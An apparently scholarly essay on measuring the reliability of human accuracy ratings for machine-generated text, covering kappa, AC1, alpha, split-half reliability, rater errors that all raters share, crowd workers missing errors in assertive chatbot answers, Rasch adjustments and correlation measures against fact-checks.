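For the 100 texts, AC1's chance agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91. In the balanced example, AC1 and kappa are both 0.84. When errors become rare, kappa falls to 0.29 and AC1 rises to 0.91.

With Q categories, AC1's expected agreement is the sum of p(1 − p) over the categories, divided by Q − 1. AC2 gives partial credit for near misses, set by a Q-by-Q table of weights. Its observed agreement is the average credit, and its expected agreement is AC1's multiplied by the table's average row total.

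I don't think AC1 is a good main coefficient for accuracy judgements, because its model of guessing doesn't fit them. If two people each mark a random 6% of the texts as inaccurate without reading them, they will agree on about 88.7% of the texts. Kappa will be around 0, as it should be, but AC1 will be about 0.87. Gwet also assumes that a rater who isn't guessing is right, but people can be quite sure that a false statement is true. In Gwet's own example, AC1 is 0.94 even though the raters never agreed on who belonged in the rare category.

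Between them, the raters flagged only ten of the 100 texts, so there is very little evidence about how well they recognise an inaccurate text. The kappa of 0.29 therefore doesn't prove that they are bad raters. Its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.65, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 in the balanced example.

The two-by-two table is the most useful thing to report, because readers can calculate any coefficient from it. Separate agreement figures for each category are also easy to understand. Of the two raters' 12 "inaccurate" judgements, 4 were matched by the other rater, so agreement on inaccurate texts is 0.33. For accurate texts it is 180 out of 188, or 0.96. Kappa or alpha should come with its interval, and AC1 can be included as well if readers expect it.

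A larger sample helps only if it is much larger. Artstein and Poesio cite a recommendation that each category be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If 6% of texts are inaccurate, that takes about 1,400 texts. Adding texts known to contain errors reduces the number needed, but kappa then describes the new mix rather than the original.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Many papers compare their coefficient with a fixed threshold. Two sets of thresholds are common, and they come from different fields.

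The stricter set comes from content analysis, in which researchers sort material such as news articles into categories. In his 1980 textbook, Klaus Krippendorff suggested treating values above 0.80 as good and values from 0.67 to 0.80 as enough for tentative conclusions. Jean Carletta brought these figures to computational linguistics in 1996. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff originally worded the 0.67 threshold very cautiously and later described even 0.80 as "a pretty low standard".

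The verbal labels for kappa come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch and are most popular in medicine. A kappa up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these benchmarks were arbitrary.

A kappa of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" by one standard but low enough to discard the data by the other. Neither standard is based on how much a given amount of disagreement distorts a study's conclusions.

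Whether ratings meet a threshold also depends on which coefficient a researcher picks. Krippendorff's small dataset misses 0.80 if its categories are treated as unordered and passes if they are treated as ordered. Artstein and Poesio constructed an example in which pi is 0.7995 and kappa is 0.8013, although they admit that it took a lot of experimentation. The problem is much worse with AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, two clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, which is labelled "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial" on the same scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the kappa labels for AC1.

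The minimum acceptable agreement coefficient for accuracy ratings should depend on how the ratings will be used. A threshold of 0.80 isn't excessive if one person's rating decides whether a text gets published, but a much lower one may be enough if researchers will average hundreds of ratings to compare two systems. In a handbook chapter, Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data, not just to accept or reject an annotation scheme. A single coefficient can hide that one rater disagrees with the others, or that the raters agree well on short texts and badly on long ones.

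### Should correlation count as reliability?

Applying the stricter thresholds would rule out most human evaluations of generated text. In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) reviewed 135 papers with human evaluations from ten years of conferences on text generation. Only 24 papers reported any agreement, and nine of those used a coefficient that didn't suit their data. Average agreement was 0.62 for Krippendorff's alpha, 0.53 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.40 for Cohen's kappa, all below 0.67.

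Amidei and colleagues argue that people differ in background knowledge, education and ideas about good language, so two judges can reasonably give different scores for something like fluency. Training judges until they all agree would remove variation that real readers have. They consider it more important that judges are consistent relative to each other, so that one judge's scores predict another's. They therefore recommend reporting a correlation beside the agreement coefficient, rather than dismissing the evaluations as worthless.

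Their clearest case is Flickr-8k, a set of 5,822 image descriptions that three experts scored from 1 to 4 for correctness. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.52, below the 0.67 threshold. But when the experts disagreed, the second consistently gave higher scores than the first, and the third higher than the second. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a correlation for ordered data, was 0.98.

The gap between 0.52 and 0.98 is misleadingly large, however. Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the scores, so it treats a one-point disagreement the same as a three-point one. Gamma compares the number of pairs of texts that two raters put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. It overstates agreement because it leaves out every pair that either rater scored as a tie, and ties are common on a four-point scale.

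For example, suppose two raters judge the accuracy of 100 texts. Rater A calls ten inaccurate, and Rater B calls two of those ten inaccurate and the other 98 texts accurate. Gamma is a perfect 1.00 even though B disagrees with A on eight of the ten texts A flagged, because the raters never rank two texts in opposite orders. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.43 and kappa is 0.31. Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that gamma tends to be higher than other correlations, but it is a particularly bad choice when errors are rare.

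Krippendorff, whom they quote, raises a more basic objection, that a correlation can be perfect even when no two scores are the same. Correlation therefore hides differences in strictness, which can change a study's result. For example, a lenient rater might give System A's texts a 6 and System B's a 7, while a strict rater would give them a 3 and a 4. Their scores correlate perfectly, and both raters prefer System B. But if the lenient rater scores only System A's texts and the strict rater only System B's, System A scores higher, 6 to 4.

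The argument that raters can legitimately differ is also weaker for accuracy than for fluency. If two readers disagree about whether a half-time score is wrong, one of them is mistaken, which is not necessarily true when they disagree about whether a sentence flows well. They can still reasonably differ over how many points to deduct for a wrong score, and a correlation is informative for that kind of difference.

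The recommendation to report both consistency and absolute agreement is sound, as long as the two coefficients are comparable. The intraclass correlation is convenient because it has a version for each. If consistency is 0.50 and absolute agreement is 0.40, the difference comes from some raters being stricter than others, and researchers can deal with it by having every rater judge every system or by adjusting for each rater's average. If both are low, the raters disagree about which texts are better, and adjusting for strictness will not help.

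### Factual consistency in news summaries

*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* tested how reliably people rate factual consistency, a quality very close to accuracy. The researchers took 100 articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and had four programs summarise every article. CNN/DailyMail summaries typically have three sentences and XSum summaries have one. Crowd workers then judged whether the summaries were consistent with the article, which they could read alongside.

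One group of workers rated each summary from 1 to 5. Another used best-worst scaling, picking the most and least consistent of each article's four summaries. Two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons between four items (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017, *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*). In both groups, three workers judged each summary.

The researchers measured reliability in two ways. Alpha shows how well workers agreed about individual summaries, and split-half reliability shows whether a repeat of the study would give the four programs similar average scores. The split-half method comes from Steen and Markert's *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021). They randomly divided their judgements into two halves with no raters or articles in common, calculated each program's average score in both halves, and correlated the two sets of averages. They repeated this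 1,000 times and averaged the correlations.

| Method | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, 1 to 5 | 0.044 | 0.456 | 0.220 | 0.928 |
| Ratings, 1 to 10 | 0.129 | 0.514 | 0.295 | 0.949 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.158 | 0.877 | 0.248 | 0.903 |

Every alpha in the table is far below 0.67, yet some of the split-half figures are above 0.90. Steen and Markert got a similar result when they had people rate summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence and repetition. Their alphas were 0.22 and 0.27, and their split-half reliabilities were 0.96 and 0.95.

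Both kinds of figure can be right. Alpha reflects how reliable one person's rating of one summary is, while each half of the news study averages about 150 ratings per program, which cancels out most of the noise.

A rough calculation shows that the same scale worked so much better on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail because the programs' average ratings were further apart. If a single rating varies by about one point around its program's average, an average of 150 ratings has a noise variance of 1/150, or 0.0067. The programs' average ratings on XSum were 3.35, 3.29, 3.43 and 2.79, which have a variance of 0.084. The expected split-half reliability is then 0.084 / (0.084 + 0.0067), or about 0.93. On CNN/DailyMail the averages were 3.89, 3.86, 4.02 and 3.86, with a variance of only 0.0055, and the same formula gives 0.45. Both results are surprisingly close to the published figures, given that the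 calculation treats the observed differences between programs as the true ones and all the ratings as independent.

The small differences on CNN/DailyMail also help explain the alpha of 0.044. Most summaries got a 4 or a 5, so the expected disagreement was small, and ordinary noise was enough to bring alpha close to zero. This is the same rare-error effect, on a five-point scale. Differences in workers' strictness lowered agreement further. On average, the ranges of scores that two workers used overlapped by 67% on CNN/DailyMail and by 88% on XSum. Individual workers weren't very consistent either. When 43 of them repeated their ratings a week later, the ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points.

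The split-half reliability of 0.93 is based on only four programs and mainly shows that the ratings could pick out the worst one. On XSum, three of the programs were within 0.14 points of each other and the fourth was half a point behind. If a second study had found the same averages but with the top three programs in reverse order, the correlation between the two studies would still have been 0.92. In fact, different programs came second on the 5-point and 10-point scales in both datasets.

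Best-worst scaling was clearly more reliable on CNN/DailyMail, perhaps because it forces workers to choose between summaries that they would otherwise all give a 5. It also did better when Kiritchenko and Mohammad had people judge how positive 3,207 words and phrases were, reaching a split-half reliability of 0.95 with less than a third of the judgements that a nine-point scale needed. Steen and Markert found that ranking was more reliable than rating for coherence, but less reliable for repetition, where most summaries had no repetition and raters weren't allowed to declare a tie. Accurate texts could cause the same problem, because picking the worst of four summaries is arbitrary if none of them contains an error.

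Best-worst scaling is also limited as a replacement for fact-checking because it shows which summary of an article is the most accurate, but not whether that summary is accurate. Raters would pick a best and a worst from four summaries with one error each, and would do the same for four with ten errors each. A rating scale can at least express the difference between the two sets, even if individual raters use it unreliably.

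## When raters agree and are wrong

Better scales and clearer instructions can make raters more consistent, but they can still be wrong. Agreement coefficients measure only how closely ratings match each other, so a mistake that all raters make counts as agreement.

Reiter (2023), in *A bad way to measure hallucination*, gives an example that could fool a whole group of raters. A sentence from a basketball story says the Warriors pulled away at the end and outscored the Nuggets 42–25 over the last 12 minutes. Both teams actually scored 25 points in that period and the Warriors lost the game, but the sentence reads like any other match report.

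Suppose five raters judge ten sentences, two of which are false. All five mark one false sentence, which credits a player with 900 points, as wrong, but they all accept the other, the sentence about the Warriors. The raters agree on every sentence, so percent agreement, kappa and alpha are all 1, even though they found only half of the errors. They would have given the same answers if the Warriors had won that way, so no statistic calculated from the ratings alone can distinguish the two cases.

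Unanimity would be strong evidence if raters made their mistakes independently. If each of five raters had a 30% chance of missing an error, all five would miss it about once in 400 times. Agreement is weaker evidence the more often raters miss the same errors.

In practice, raters share only part of their error. Suppose a rating is the sum of the text's true accuracy, an error that all raters share (perhaps because the text sounds confident) and the individual rater's noise. Accuracy and noise each have a variance of 1. The shared error has a variance of S and is unrelated to accuracy. The agreement between two raters is then (1 + S) / (2 + S), and the average of k raters correlates with true accuracy at 1 / √(1 + S + 1/k).

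| Variance of shared error (S) | Agreement between single raters | Correlation with accuracy: one rater | Ten raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

As the shared error grows, raters agree more but their ratings track accuracy less closely. When S is 3, agreement reaches the strict 0.80 threshold, but adding more raters cannot raise the correlation with accuracy above 0.50.

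### Crowd workers and confident texts

In *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone causes errors of this kind. They had five language models, including Llama 2, summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. In a hidden instruction, they told the model to answer cautiously, as if it didn't know the topic, or assertively, as if it knew the topic very well. In other instructions, they asked for simple or complex language.

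Crowd workers then marked whether each response contained any of seven kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues told them to use Google or Wikipedia to check for factual errors. The researchers also carefully checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer.

| Style of response | Crowd workers: factual error | Authors: factual error |
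|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

In every style, the crowd marked far fewer errors than the authors did. It also ranked the baseline, cautious and assertive responses in the opposite order. Someone who used the crowd's figures to choose the most accurate of the three would have picked the assertive style, in which the authors found the most errors.

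The workers probably didn't look much up. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. At that rate, a pair took less than three minutes, which is very little time to check two texts for seven kinds of error.

Hosking and colleagues' figures have limits too. They served as their own experts, knew what they were testing and could presumably recognise an assertive response. They acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. Judging by the percentages, they checked only about 48 to 60 responses per style. For the baseline, 12 errors in 59 responses give a 95% interval from 12% to 32%, well above the crowd's 4.3%. For cautious responses, the interval runs from 6% to 25% and includes the crowd's figure for that style.

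Errors appeared in 14 of 57 assertive responses and 6 of 48 cautious ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that tone affected the crowd is stronger. The gap between crowd and authors was 17 points wider for assertive responses than for cautious ones, with a rough 95% interval from 2 to 32 points.

None of this was visible in the agreement between raters. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, with different responses, agreement on factual errors was 0.64 as measured by AC1, which Hosking and colleagues call good. Two people who each marked a random 16% of the responses as containing factual errors would get about the same value.

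### Medical answers from newer chatbots

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) found that people also miss errors in newer texts. They collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers first rated each answer's accuracy on a three-point scale, then marked errors section by section.

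An AI judge also looked for errors. Wherever the annotators disagreed with each other or with the AI judge, medical experts and professional fact-checkers decided who was right. A single annotator found only 21% of the sections with errors when measured against the medical experts' decisions, and 20% when measured against the fact-checkers'.

Many of these errors were missed by every annotator. The AI judge flagged 389 sections that none of them had marked. The medical experts rejected only 62 of all the sections it flagged, so they must have confirmed at least 327 of the 389.

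The average quick rating of an answer correlated at −0.39 with the share of its sections that contained errors. Most longer answers with a perfect average rating had at least one wrong section. For answers of one or two sections that were all wrong, the most common rating was "fully accurate".

An agreement coefficient would have shown a problem here, since alpha was only 0.16 for the ratings and 0.15 for the sections. But researchers often respond to low agreement by keeping only the items on which everyone agrees, which would have made things worse. The annotators were unanimous on 1,339 sections and called only six of them wrong. Measured against those labels, the AI judge appears to be right about 2% of the time when it flags an error, compared with 90% when measured against the experts' labels.

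However, the experts' labels are an imperfect reference. The experts judged only disputed sections, so errors that both the annotators and the AI judge missed weren't counted. They also saw the AI judge's comments before making their final decision, and a persuasive comment may have swayed them. When two medical experts checked the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was 0.05 because they called nearly everything an error.

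### Four counts of errors in basketball stories

Raters in the previous two studies found too few errors, but raters given a different task have found far too many. Puduppully and Lapata (2021), in *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, showed crowd workers a table of game statistics and four sentences from a basketball story. For each sentence, workers counted the facts that the table supported and those it contradicted. Many papers on basketball stories have used some version of this task.

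Two teams repeated the study with the same sentences and the same form: González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and Bugarín-Diz (2023), in *Some lessons learned reproducing human evaluation of a data-to-text system*, and Watson and Gkatzia (2023), in *Unveiling NLG Human-Evaluation Reproducibility*. Watson and Gkatzia also gave a small part of the task to colleagues and students. Reiter compared the results for stories by human sportswriters:

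| Study | Raters | Mean incorrect facts, as published | Mean × 4 | Alpha, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puduppully and Lapata | Crowd workers | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| González-Corbelle and colleagues | Crowd workers | 0.66 | 2.64 | 0.22 |
| Watson and Gkatzia | Crowd workers | 1.525 | 6.10 | 0.12 |
| Watson and Gkatzia | Colleagues and students | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

Reiter reads the published means as errors per four-sentence extract. The careful fact-check by Thomson and colleagues found 1.58 errors per human-written story, not counting claims that nobody could check. If a story has about 12 sentences, a four-sentence extract should contain about 0.5 errors.

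However, the published means are almost certainly per sentence. In Watson and Gkatzia's crowd study, three workers judged each of 20 extracts. A mean of 1.525 over 60 answers would give a total of 91.5 errors, which is impossible because errors are counted in whole numbers. Over 240 sentence ratings, the total is exactly 366. The fourth column therefore multiplies the means by four. On this reading, the original workers and the academics found about half the expected number of errors, and the crowd workers in the two replications found 5 and 12 times the expected number.

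This strengthens Reiter's conclusion that the method is a bad way to measure errors. Reiter noted that the average of the four published means, 0.58, was close to the estimate of 0.5. But the average per extract is 2.3, so pooling the four studies wouldn't have given the right answer either.

The comparison between systems mostly failed to replicate. Puduppully and Lapata found that their new system made significantly fewer errors than two of its rivals. González-Corbelle and colleagues confirmed this for only one of the two, and Watson and Gkatzia, who used crowd workers, confirmed it for neither. Those workers counted about 1.53 errors per sentence in both the sportswriters' stories and the new system's.

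Reiter suspects three causes:

- Workers may not have known what counts as an error. The sentence about the Warriors has one wrong number and two wrong descriptions, and some workers may have counted only the number.
- Some workers were probably careless.
- Workers only had to give a total. Marking each error first and then counting the marks is more reliable.

The replications support the first two. Some of Watson and Gkatzia's participants were unsure what a "fact" was, and many thought the task required some knowledge of the sport. The only check on answers rejected people who reported about 20 or more facts, so it couldn't catch someone who answered "1" every time. An experienced worker warned González-Corbelle and colleagues that requiring 1,000 completed tasks was too lenient, and suggested 10,000.

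Stricter screening has limited benefit. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed an attention check that was meant to be easy, despite pre-screening and a bonus for passing. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers rechecked 108 errors that crowd workers had marked in texts written from data, and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct, even though the workers had passed a qualification test.

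The academics' higher alpha doesn't show that their results are more robust, although Watson and Gkatzia think it does. The academics' figure for human-written stories comes from a single error in 16 sentence ratings. They also found no errors in the output of one neural system, where the original workers had counted 0.67 per sentence. They may have been right about those sentences, or they may have agreed because they all overlooked the same errors.

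### What averaging removes

A halo effect occurs when a first impression spreads to other judgements. Hosking and colleagues found signs of one when they showed workers a response that belonged to a different prompt. The workers were paying attention, because they rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false and the instructions said to ignore the prompt when judging facts. They seem to have decided that the response was bad and then assumed that it contained errors.

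Fluent writing can make false statements more believable. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) review psychological research showing that people are more likely to believe statements that are easy to process. They argue that rating scales are therefore risky for judging factual correctness, although 9 of the 19 medical papers they sampled used such scales to judge correctness and completeness. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators filling in gaps and resolving contradictions in fluent chatbot answers themselves.

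Individual raters also have habits. Some are stricter than others, and some rarely leave the middle of the scale. Ratings are unstable too: Elangovan and colleagues cite a study in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again shortly afterwards. Averaging deals with these problems very unevenly:

| Source of error | Effect of averaging more raters |
|---|---|
| Changes of mind from one moment to the next | Removes most of it |
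| Some raters stricter than others | Removes it if raters get texts at random, but not if the whole group is too lenient |
| Keeping to the middle of the scale | Leaves the differences between texts too small |
| Careless answers | Leaves a pull away from the ends of the scale |
| First impressions | Removes personal taste, but not impressions that most readers share |
| Trust in fluent or assertive writing | Removes almost none of it |

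Careless answers cancel out only when they are as likely to be too high as too low. When a sentence has no errors, a careless worker can report too many but not too few, so careless answers push the average count up. This may partly explain why the crowd counts in the two replications were so high. Similarly, careless ratings on a seven-point scale pull the average for a perfectly accurate text below 7.

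Statistical models can adjust for strictness and for use of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing. It predicts the odds that a rater gives a score of k rather than k − 1:

log odds = quality of the text − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for score k

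For example, suppose that when comparing a score of 6 with a 5, quality minus difficulty minus the threshold equals 1. A lenient rater with severity −1 then has log odds of 2 and is about seven times as likely to give a 6 as a 5, while a strict rater with severity +1 has log odds of 0 and is equally likely to give either. Each rater also has their own thresholds, so the model can account for a rater who almost never gives a 1 or a 7.

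Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to news summaries that 15 trained raters had scored for accuracy and three other qualities. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. But nobody fact-checked the summaries for comparison, so it isn't clear that the new ranking is closer to the truth.

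The model can't detect errors that all raters share, because it estimates each rater's severity by comparison with the other raters. If all 15 raters trust assertive summaries too much, the model will overestimate the quality of those summaries.

### Changing the task

Adding raters doesn't remove the errors they share, so researchers have tried changing what raters do. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting a text into single facts, so that a good overall impression has less influence. In *LongEval* (2023), annotators were more consistent when they judged summaries in smaller units, such as clauses, and the standard deviation between their scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8.

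That is evidence about agreement, though. A score built from many small judgements will vary less even if the judgements are no more accurate. Cecil and Freedman's annotators went through answers section by section and still missed about four fifths of the errors. Splitting up a text also hides statements that are true but misleading in context, like the one about Isaiah Thomas's 15 points.

Asking raters for evidence isn't always enough to make their ratings accurate. Cecil and Freedman told the students and AI researchers to name at least one source, and every group of annotators still missed most errors.

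AI tools can help by pointing to possible errors for people to check. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), researchers reviewed errors suggested by a language model in 500 summaries that an existing dataset labelled as consistent with their source. They confirmed errors in 128 of the summaries.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of help against reference labels. High-quality human raters had labelled 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. Crowd workers using online research and an AI checker with a search engine judged the same sentences.

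| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One crowd worker | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of crowd workers | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with a crowd vote on the 280 sentences it was least sure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with workers also seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, so if their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of five would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, so roughly half of its mistakes probably come from sentences that misled many workers at once.

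The AI checker's effect depended on what it showed the workers. On the 280 uncertain sentences, search results and quotations raised a single worker's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When workers also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences where the AI was right and worse on those where it was wrong, with no clear overall gain.

Adding a second AI judge may not solve this, because AI judges can also agree and be wrong. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two AI judges matched human raters about as well as the humans matched each other, but the judges shared about two thirds of their errors. Together they accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that humans had rejected.

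The benefit of AI help also depended on the workers' experience. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers after several rounds, a single worker without help was right 82.7% of the time. That was a bigger improvement than the majority vote had brought in the first round. By then, search results and quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made workers less accurate.

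## Comparing ratings with fact-checks

A comparison needs two scores for every text, one from the raters and one from the fact-checkers. Suppose fact-checkers find 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and 26 errors in six texts, and the same texts get mean ratings of 6.5, 6.2, 6.0, 5.6, 5.1 and 4.9 out of 7. The raters put the texts in the right order, but they rated the text with 26 errors well above 4, the midpoint of the scale. A reader who saw only that rating would think the text was fairly accurate. These ratings would therefore get a perfect score on statistics that compare only the order of the texts, but a poor score on some others.

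### Three correlation coefficients

Texts with more errors should get lower ratings, so correlations between error counts and ratings are normally negative. The figures below have the sign reversed, so 1 means the ratings track accuracy perfectly.

Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a text's number of errors, y is its rating, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. For the six texts, the numerator is −28.67 and the denominator is √(419.3 × 1.988), or 28.88. With the sign reversed, r is 0.993.

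Pearson's r treats the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, and it reaches −1 only if each extra error lowers the rating by the same amount. Ratings can't keep falling steadily on a scale that stops at 1, and raters may also react less to each further error. If texts with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 errors get ratings of 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, each rating corresponds to exactly one error count, but r is −0.91 rather than −1 because the points lie on a curve.

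A single extreme text can also make the correlation much stronger. Suppose five texts have 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 errors and ratings of 6, 5, 6, 5 and 6. The correlation between errors and ratings is zero. Adding a sixth text with 40 errors and a rating of 2 changes it to −0.94, although errors and ratings are still uncorrelated among the first five.

Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks. The most accurate text gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on, and tied texts share the average of their ranks. Rho is 1 for both the six texts and the curved example. It is 0.46 in the example with the terrible text, because that text counts only as the last of six, however bad it is. Many textbooks give a shortcut formula based on the differences between ranks, but it is exact only when there are no ties.

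Kendall's tau is calculated from pairs of texts. Six texts make 15 pairs. A pair is concordant if the text with fewer errors has the higher rating, and discordant if it has the lower one. The simplest version, tau-a, is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for the six texts, since all 15 pairs are concordant.

### Ties

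Ties are unavoidable on a short scale. If one person rates 100 texts from 1 to 7, at least 15 must get the same rating. Suppose a single rater gave the six texts 7, 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5, which are the mean ratings rounded to whole numbers. Four of the 15 pairs would be tied, and the other 11 would be in the right order.

| Coefficient | Mean ratings | Whole-number ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.99 | 0.91 |
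| Spearman's rho | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Kendall's tau-a | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Most software calculates tau-b, which divides by √[(C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)] instead of the total number of pairs. C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the error counts, and T₂ is the number tied only in the ratings. Here the denominator is √(11 × 15), or 12.85, so tau-b is 11/12.85, or 0.86.

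Averaging several ratings breaks many ties that taking the median would preserve, which can change the correlation considerably. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Sonnet rate the relevance of each news summary 20 times. On summaries where three human experts all gave the same rating, the Spearman correlation with the experts was 0.49 for the model's median rating and 0.60 for its mean.

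Fact-checks also produce ties, and these are often real. Two texts with no errors should get about the same rating. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows that the usual versions of tau give no credit for matching these ties. In its example, experts score six items 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scorer gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one pair wrong. A second gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets six pairs wrong because the four items the experts consider equal all receive different scores. Tau-b is nearly the same for both, at 0.78 for the first scorer and 0.77 for the second.

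Deutsch and colleagues recommend pairwise accuracy instead, the share of pairs that a scorer orders correctly or correctly treats as tied. The first scorer gets 14 of 15 pairs right, or 0.93, and the second gets 9 right, or 0.60. The treatment of ties matters more as texts improve. In their English-to-German translation data, experts gave equal scores to 53% of the pairs they compared, mostly because both translations were free of errors.

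Pairwise accuracy has the opposite problem with mean ratings, which are rarely exactly equal. If two texts have no errors but are rated 6.43 and 6.40, the pair counts as wrong. Deutsch and colleagues therefore treat scores as tied when they differ by less than a small threshold, which they choose to give the highest accuracy. Researchers who do this should choose the threshold on one set of texts and measure accuracy on another, or the result will be too favourable.

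Ties between coarse ratings may not deserve the same trust. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, point out that the argument for rewarding ties relies on detailed expert scores and may not apply to ratings from 1 to 5. The argument is stronger when a fact-check is the reference, because two texts with no errors are equally accurate, although two texts with five errors each may differ in accuracy if one has worse errors.

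Ties also cause a problem when researchers calculate a correlation for each small group of texts and average the results. If a rater gives every text in a group a 6, the correlation is undefined, and software usually leaves the group out. The remaining groups may be the easy ones. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one automatic scorer's scores into a few broad categories, its average tau-b rose sharply because many of the difficult groups had dropped out. Researchers should report how many groups they excluded.

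### The right order and the right values

None of these coefficients shows that the text with 26 errors got a rating above the midpoint, because correlations ignore absolute levels.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two AI judges with human ratings. LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.275 with the human ratings. They were off by an average of 27.7 points and too high by an average of 23.0, so most of the error was leniency. Qwen2.5-7B's scores had a correlation of 0.340 and were 9.5 points too high on average. Subtracting a constant would correct each judge's leniency, but the correlations are so low that their scores would still be a poor guide to individual items.

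*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests AI judges in two steps for a similar reason. A judge must first reach a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus. Its average kappa with the human annotators must then be within one standard deviation of the annotators' average kappa with each other (0.801). Checking correlation first makes sense because researchers can correct a judge that is too lenient but not one that ranks the answers wrongly.

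Two common measures of absolute agreement are Lin's concordance coefficient and the Bland-Altman limits of agreement. Both involve subtracting one score from the other or comparing their averages, so researchers first have to calibrate the ratings by finding out how many errors each rating stands for.

One way is to take the scale at its word. Suppose researchers decide that 7 means no errors and 1 means 30 errors, so that each point below 7 stands for five errors. Another way is to fit a line to texts that have both a rating and a fact-check. For the six texts, the line that predicts errors best is

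errors = 95.1 − 14.4 × rating

| Errors found | Mean rating | Errors at five per point | Errors from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| 14 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 14.3 |
| 20 | 5.1 | 9.5 | 21.6 |
| 26 | 4.9 | 10.5 | 24.4 |

Lin's coefficient is

2 × covariance / (variance of x + variance of y + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

The agreement coefficient equals 1 only if every pair of values is identical, and it falls if one set of values is higher on average or more spread out. It is 0.41 at five errors per point and 0.99 with the fitted line. Pearson's r is 0.993 for both columns.

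The limits of agreement show how far off a single estimate may be. Each text's difference is the estimated number of errors minus the number found, and the limits lie 1.96 standard deviations below and above the mean difference. About 95% of differences should fall between them if the differences are roughly normally distributed. At five errors per point, the mean difference is −6.3 and the limits are −18.1 and +5.6. With the fitted line, the mean is 0 and the limits are −2.2 and +2.2.

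Bland and Altman also recommend plotting the differences. Unlike the limits, the plot would show that the ratings are most misleading for the worst texts, which an editor most needs to catch. At five errors per point, the estimate is half an error too high for the best text and 15.5 errors too low for the worst.
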